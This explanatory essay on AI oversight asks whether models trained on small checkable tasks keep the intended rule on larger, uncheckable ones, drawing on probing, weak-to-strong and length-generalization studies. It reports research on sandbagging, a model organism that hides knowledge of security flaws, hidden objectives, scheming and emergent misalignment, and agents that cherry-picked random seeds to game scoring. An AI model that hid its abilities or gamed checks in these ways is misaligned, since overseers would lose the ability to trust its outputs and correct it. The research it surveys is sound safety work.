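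The trained model's mistakes had a pattern. Its choices matched a simple rule, which always picks the response that a language model predicts better, on 70% of test examples, but matched the intended rule on only 66%. Clymer and colleagues suggest that features common in internet text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner, are easier for a model to learn, but they call their evidence for this weak.

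The benchmark consists of the 15 most difficult pairs and was used to test seven training methods. The best method adjusted the model using the average difference between its internal activations on good and bad responses, but it still scored close to chance or worse on six of the 15 pairs. The tests don't cover superhuman work, because a model could pass all of them by imitating human judgment.

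### Alice and Bob

A model's internal activations may contain a correct answer that its output doesn't give. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make errors and then looked for the correct answers in their activations. The training labels were correct when the question contained the name "Alice" and followed a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". They trained eight language models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

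In the addition dataset, the model judged whether a stated sum was true. Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so for 653 + 49, Alice accepts the correct sum, 702, and Bob accepts 802. The size of the smaller number determined the difficulty of each problem.

The team then fitted probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. It trained them only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, with correct labels, and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. It measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

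| Probe | AUROC on hard questions |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on Bob's questions, with Bob's labels | 0.53 |
| Best method, trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's | 0.79 |
| Trained and tested on Alice's questions, with correct labels | 0.87 |

The best method recovered 75% of the gap between the first and last rows. On addition it recovered 81%, and the seven methods ranged from 73% to 92%. A separate detector, also fitted only on Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It could warn an overseer that an answer might be unreliable, but it could not supply the correct answer.

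The results depended on which layer the probe was on. Probes on later layers sometimes learned to predict the model's output, so they repeated Bob's wrong answers. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on questions like those in training. An overseer could apply this rule without labels for hard questions, but Mallen and colleagues chose it partly because middle layers had done well in tests with known answers.

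The models' own training also included correct labels for Alice's hard questions, which gave them unusual help in representing the truth. Only the probes were limited to easy questions. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can often find knowledge that training has made useful to a model, but not that a model trained only on easy questions will have such knowledge or give answers that reflect it.

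### Results since 2025

Later results are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes generalize reasonably well with limited supervision. Canavan and colleagues had one clear success among their failures. Their probe trained on comparisons of two numbers distinguished malicious computer commands from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.87 in a model with 70 billion weights, compared with 0.67 in a model with 8 billion.

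*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a result close to what Christiano hoped for. In 2025 Li and colleagues trained models to admit mistakes on simple factual questions, and the models then also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests.

When Bottman and Oblomkov's models learned to bluff on one version of the logic task, a probe fitted before that training could still recover the correct answer. But *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) presents a model that hides its knowledge of security flaws in code, and every elicitation method the team tried on it failed.

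### What checking can secure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described a more limited hope, the "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis. Sandbagging means performing below one's ability, usually on purpose. The hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, if a model can do a task and people can check whether it has done it, existing training methods can get the model to do it. This covers models that are not wildly superhuman, including those that would prefer not to cooperate.

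Carlsmith gives the example of a computer that its owner doesn't know how to hack. Only someone who had hacked it could make a blue banana appear on the screen, so the owner can recognize success without knowing how to achieve it. If a model has the necessary skill, it can be rewarded during training whenever the banana appears.

The main objection is that training can only reward successes, and a model that never makes a real attempt may not produce any. Trainers who know how to do the task can solve this problem with a demonstration, so Carlsmith finds the hypothesis easier to defend when it is limited to such tasks. A model may also be unable to tell which tasks people can demonstrate, perhaps with help from other AI systems, so failing on purpose could lead to the retraining it was meant to avoid. Carlsmith is unsure whether the hypothesis is true.

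If it is true, developers could test reliably for many dangerous abilities and get useful safety work from models they don't trust. They could also use models that do checkable tasks to help check harder tasks, then use those results to check even harder ones. But each step needs a reliable check at the new level. Carlsmith's example is ideas for making AI safe. If people can't tell which ideas will work, they can only train a model to produce ideas that look good to them.

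Getting a model to do its best on tasks we can check doesn't show which rule it follows on tasks we can't. In the calculator example, the hypothesis holds for both models, since both give the right answer to every sum that fits the display.

Training only on checkable tasks may also do little for performance elsewhere. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared models trained on problems with verifiable answers to models trained on open-ended conversations with a reward model. The two performed about equally well on verifiable benchmarks, but the models trained on verifiable answers did much worse on open-ended ones. Another AI model judged the open-ended answers, so those scores also measure what a checker accepts.

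## What the cases share and where oversight differs

The table gives one result from each group of experiments. "Built in" means the task knowledge that people put into the network, the data or the prompt.

| Case | Measure of size | Source of labels | Built in | Check on large answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with coupled positions | Digits | Exact sums up to 30 digits | Reversed answers, one position number per column | Exact arithmetic | Median run above 95% at 200 digits |
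| 17 regular languages | Symbols in the string | Correct labels up to 50 symbols | Little beyond tuned training settings | Short programs | Success on 13 languages, failure on 4 |
| Mazes | Width of the grid | Correct routes on 9×9 mazes | Repeated layers that reread the maze on every pass | An ordinary path-finding program | 97% at 59×59 |
| Shortest paths | Nodes | Exact distances on a few small graphs | The minimum operation, the number of rounds, a special penalty | Bellman-Ford algorithm | Similar error at 64 and 1,024 nodes, for a fixed number of steps |
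| Self-training on multiplication | Digits | Exact products up to 5 × 5 digits, then the models' own answers | Written steps, a schedule, filters | Exact arithmetic | Near perfect at 9 × 9 digits |
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | Unknown pretraining text | Rules in the prompt, sometimes the algorithm | A program that checks each move | Collapse from 7 or 8 disks in models from early 2025 |
| Iterated amplification | Elements or nodes | Answers built from smaller answers | How to split each question | Exact computation | All five tasks learned, up to size 64 |
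| Exam questions | School grade, reasoning steps | Answer keys for easy questions | A model that had already read widely | Answer keys | Usually 70–100% of the gap recovered |
| "Quirky" models that give some false answers | Difficulty of the question | Correct labels on easy questions | The choice of layer for the probe | Known answers | 75% of the gap recovered |

In every case the researchers could find out whether an answer to a large problem was right, which an overseer can't do for problems beyond the checkable range. The cases differ from one another in where the labels came from and how much of the solution people supplied, so they support different parts of the inference from small problems to large ones.

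### Is one rule right at every size?

For sums and shortest paths, a rule that is correct on small instances is also correct on large ones by definition. Other tasks change as they grow. River Crossing, for example, becomes impossible at six pairs, so a model that always lists a series of crossings will be wrong there.

Some hard questions may have no answer. In their tests, Canavan and colleagues don't let a training method use information about which examples have an objective truth value, because an overseer of hard tasks wouldn't have it.

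A defender of extrapolation can reply that the rule for honesty, "report what you believe", is the same for ten lines of code and a million, even if people can check only the ten. This reply is weaker for what Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which reasonable experts may disagree. If experts disagree about what counts as a good answer to a small case, their labels may not identify a single rule.

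### Do small cases single that rule out?

Small checked examples determine the answers on larger ones when something limits the possible rules tightly enough. Eight tiny graphs are enough to determine a network with five adjustable values, and 200 column steps cover all of addition. For richer classes of rules, the theorems on training length show that no general formula can give the length the checked examples must have.

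*Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of two rules that can produce the same answers on small cases. Breadth-first search visits the nodes of a graph in order of their distance from the start, while depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before turning back. For each node, a neural network has to name the node from which the search reached it. In a tree, only one route leads from the start to each node, so both searches give the same answers, and a network trained only on trees could learn either one.

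Testing a few graphs with loops would show which rule the model had learned. Trainers who can think of a rival rule can often find a small case that exposes it, as Shintani did with the faulty hundreds digit. But no small case can expose a model that has learned to give whatever answer a 20-digit calculator accepts.

### Does training find it?

Some designs succeeded with every seed the researchers tried, while the addition runs with index hints produced similar results on short sums but widely different results on long ones. The architecture can also cause problems on long inputs. Attention takes a weighted average over tokens, and averages over many tokens tend to vary less than averages over few, so later layers can receive a narrower range of values than they did in training.

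Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, measured this effect in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. On two simple retrieval tasks, rescaling the output of attention to a standard spread significantly improved results on long inputs. The rescaling reduced the mismatch between short and long inputs but didn't remove it.

The best answer to doubts about training is a certificate like the one for shortest paths, which guarantees that a network with low enough loss is correct on larger graphs. So far, such certificates exist only for algorithms the designers already knew.

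### Are the tasks alike?

A longer sum differs from a shorter one only in its number of columns, whereas the work that needs oversight may differ from checked work in subject, format, tools and length all at once. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that safety training has to carry over to new situations and to new scaffolds, the software that lets a language model use tools and act over many steps. Current safety training concentrates on short interactions, so it does little to shape behaviour over long ones. In one experiment the paper cites, training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not when it acted as an agent. It is unclear how large this gap usually is.

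OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar limit. The researchers trained a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on documents about AI alignment. On agentic tests, it was indistinguishable from a model without this training. In every test outside the training distribution, further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents.

Results don't always carry over even among exam questions. Kordi and colleagues list one earlier study in which training on the hardest examples worked best, and another in which models did best on questions as difficult as those in training.

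Researchers can test on tasks closer to the real ones, such as Christiano's questions about the tone of French sentences. But the closer a task comes to work that nobody can check, the harder it is to get the correct answers needed to score the test.

### Picking a method without the answers

Researchers usually try many designs and keep those that do well on large instances, but an overseer has to choose by performance on small ones. Suppose 20% of training runs learn the intended rule and all runs are perfect on small instances. A researcher who trains ten and reports the best on large instances has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one that learned the rule. An overseer with the same ten runs can't tell them apart, and has a 20% chance of picking a good one.

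Mahdavi and colleagues found this problem in graph networks trained on 16 nodes and tested on 64:

- One task was to find articulation points, the nodes whose removal splits a graph. Several designs scored 100% on small graphs, but between 69% and 88% on large ones.
- Another was to find the cheapest order in which to multiply a row of matrices. Training runs that reached 99.5% on small instances scored about 60% or about 80% on large ones.
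- A third was to find bridges, the edges whose removal splits a graph. Accuracy on large graphs rose from around 30% to above 90% after accuracy on small graphs was already almost perfect.

Stopping training on the last task when the small-graph results stopped improving would have produced a poor network. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) shows how much stopping early can matter on COGS, a set of English sentences for a network to translate into logical formulas. The original study stopped training when results on familiar kinds of sentences levelled off, and its network scored 35% on a test with systematically different ones. Training for longer with the same code raised the score to 65%. Three versions of the team's own model all scored 100% on familiar sentences but 62%, 78% and 80% on the different ones, and the team discovered these differences only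 by looking at results on the harder test.

Choosing the largest model isn't a safe rule either. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, a network with 5 million weights, trained on sums of up to 40 digits, got 80% of 100-digit sums right and beat a network with 268 million weights.

In other settings, performance on familiar data is a better guide to performance on new data. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) covers more than 31,000 fine-tuned models and 172 pairs of datasets. Models that did better on data like their training data also tended to do better on different data. But when every candidate scores 100% on small cases, those scores can't rank them.

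An overseer could also hold back the largest checkable cases, for example by training models on sums of up to 10 digits and choosing between them by their results at 20. Csordás and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for researchers, with a final test harder than the one used for choosing. Evidence is mixed on whether such held-out sets help. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of changes that occur in real data, reports that choosing models by their results on such sets works at least as well as using familiar data, meaning data like the training data, but notes that an earlier study of other datasets found the opposite. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), familiar data usually worked better, but the models chosen that way fell short of the best available choice by 9.26% on average.

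Holding back the largest cases for testing also measures performance only at the next size up. For example, some maze networks solved most 33×33 mazes but no 59×59 mazes.

Large test cases can also mislead if they are too uniform. One of Mahdavi and colleagues' networks scored 98% at finding bridges in large graphs, but most of those bridges lay on simple chains sticking out of the graph. The team then made 1,000 pairs of graphs, each with two dense communities. In one graph of each pair, a single edge joined the communities and was therefore a bridge, while the other graph had a second edge between them, so the first was no longer a bridge. The network judged the first edge correctly in both graphs for only seven pairs, whereas random guessing would have done so for about 250.

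### A fair test

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that choosing a model by its results on the test data leaks information about those data. A fair test of extrapolation as a method of oversight would prevent this as follows:

1. Someone outside the team keeps the answers to the large cases.
2. The team designs its method using labels on small cases only. It may look at large cases without their answers.
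3. Before seeing any large answer, the team fixes the network, the data format, the stopping rule, the number of runs and the way it would pick one run for use.
4. The team trains every run, scores them all once on the large cases and reports every result, including that of the run it would have picked.

The task should also be new, because anyone who has read the research on addition already knows that reversing the digits helps. Researchers learned that by testing on long sums.

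The automated weak-to-strong experiment came fairly close to such a test. Wen and colleagues let their agents search for methods on chat preferences and held out mathematics and code for testing. They then applied two of the methods to the held-out tasks, keeping the components fixed but allowing the settings to be tuned. The best method helped on both. The second-best recovered 0.75 of the gap on mathematics but made results on code worse, according to Anthropic. This method relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer on code.

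The search also showed that scores easily leak information. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and one of their tricks was to cherry-pick random seeds. Wen and colleagues report that limiting submissions suppressed such tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

Even careful studies use some known answers. Canavan and colleagues trained their probes under strict rules, but chose which layer to probe by how well one method did on mathematics problems with known solutions. For methods that use no labels, they decided which direction meant "true" by checking which scored better.

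### What a single check is worth

Suppose an overseer gives the intended rule a probability of 0.7 and one rival a probability of 0.3. The two agree on all small cases. Let q be the chance that the rival passes a check, and suppose the intended rule always passes. After the model passes, the probability of the intended rule is

P = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3q)

The rival always passes checks on small cases (q = 1), so P stays at 0.7 however many are run. If the rival fails a large check half the time (q = 0.5), passing one such check raises P to about 0.82.

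| Checks passed | Probability of the intended rule |
|---|---|
| Any number of small ones | 0.70 |
| One large check that the rival fails half the time | 0.82 |
| Five such checks, independent of each other | 0.99 |
| One large check that the rival fails 1% of the time | 0.70 |
| A hundred such checks, independent of each other | 0.86 |

The last two rows describe a rival like the rule that loses very long carries. An overseer would need many random large cases to detect it, so one well-chosen case is more useful than dozens of ordinary ones.

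Success on other tasks, such as sums and mazes, can change only the starting 0.7, and only as far as those tasks resemble the one that needs oversight. Suppose the successes justify starting at 0.9 if the tasks are alike in the ways that matter, and at 0.7 if they are not. An overseer who thinks there is a 25% chance that they are alike should start at 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.75.

### When nobody can score the true task

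Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), raise this difficulty for the plan to have AI agents do safety research. The true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Nobody can reliably mark such designs, so trainers might use a proxy, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests. The tasks look similar, and an agent that predicts the results well may have learned a lot about how models behave. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, an agent can become excellent at predicting them without getting better at the true task. Nobody can reliably check whether the skill carried over, because that would require marking the true task.

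The agent's performance and the link between the proxy and the true task must also hold up in real use. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about this, because trainers can keep training on data from real use. They also don't accept current models' good writing as proof that skill on checkable tasks transfers to uncheckable ones, because people can judge writing well enough to train on it directly, even without precise criteria.

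More evidence may help less than it seems to. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model isn't scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they can all be wrong. Research by AI agents may be especially prone to this because the agents share weights and training data, and human reviewers also share biases. In the example with two rules, ten independent large checks would raise the probability from 0.7 to above 0.999. If all ten test the same weakness, so that the rival rule passes either all or none of them, they would raise it only to 0.82, the same as a single check.

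Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward, predicting generalization and evaluating the true task better. To study either, they suggest using research projects whose results came out after a model's training cutoff, and tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Both resemble the real problem but have known answers.

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, had earlier drawn a distinction that helps show when a design needs this kind of transfer. Suppose a system predicts what a person would answer after thinking for a short time. People can't check every prediction, but they could check any one of them by asking the person, so trainers can look for questions on which candidate predictors disagree and find out which is right. This design doesn't rely on transfer, but a system that uses predictions about ten weeks of thought does if people can test only predictions about less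 than two weeks.

In a worse case, people can't test anything analogous to what matters. An AI system might predict pictures of paperclips perfectly, but this would reveal little about whether it aims at the right thing when it plans to make paperclips with unfamiliar technology. Taylor prefers designs that don't rely on transfer, but doesn't think designs that do are hopeless. One way to avoid relying on transfer is to split a problem into smaller ones, where possible.

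### Grounds for optimism

One hopeful possibility is that good behaviour in many settings comes from a single simple rule, which training finds more easily than a patchwork of narrow ones. Some evidence for this comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more broadly. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that models can also learn the narrow behaviour alone, but only with a special term added to the loss. The general version reached a lower loss and was more robust to disturbance.

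OpenAI researchers have tried to use the same tendency for good. They used reinforcement learning to train traits like honesty and openness to correction in one area, such as health, and found evidence that the benefits can spread to other areas. But a preference for general rules helps only if the labels fit the right rule best.

Theory can also predict success in advance, which avoids much of the selection problem. The results on formal languages predicted which tasks transformers would extend to longer strings, and the results on shortest paths gave a condition that anyone can check without the answers to large problems. But AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* notes that most explanations of how language models fail on unfamiliar inputs still come after the fact.

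Overseers may also be able to afford a few expensive checks, such as paying a team of experts to spend months on one large program. If a likely rival would fail half of these checks, passing five independent ones raises an overseer's confidence from 0.7 to 0.99. This assumes that the experts' verdicts are correct. Hase and colleagues cite a finding that people who have doctorates or are studying for them can get up to 40% of specialized physics problems wrong. If each check gave the wrong verdict 40% of the time, on right and wrong answers alike, one pass would raise confidence from 0.7 to only about 0.74.

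Poor extrapolation might offer some protection against deception. AISI says that deceptive goals probably require length generalization, along with the ability to use information from training that isn't in the prompt. A model trained on short tasks would have to keep up its deception over much longer ones, and might fail at this as it fails at long sums. But a training method that helps honest behaviour last through long tasks could help deceptive behaviour last too, so an overseer can't safely assume that only honesty will extrapolate well.
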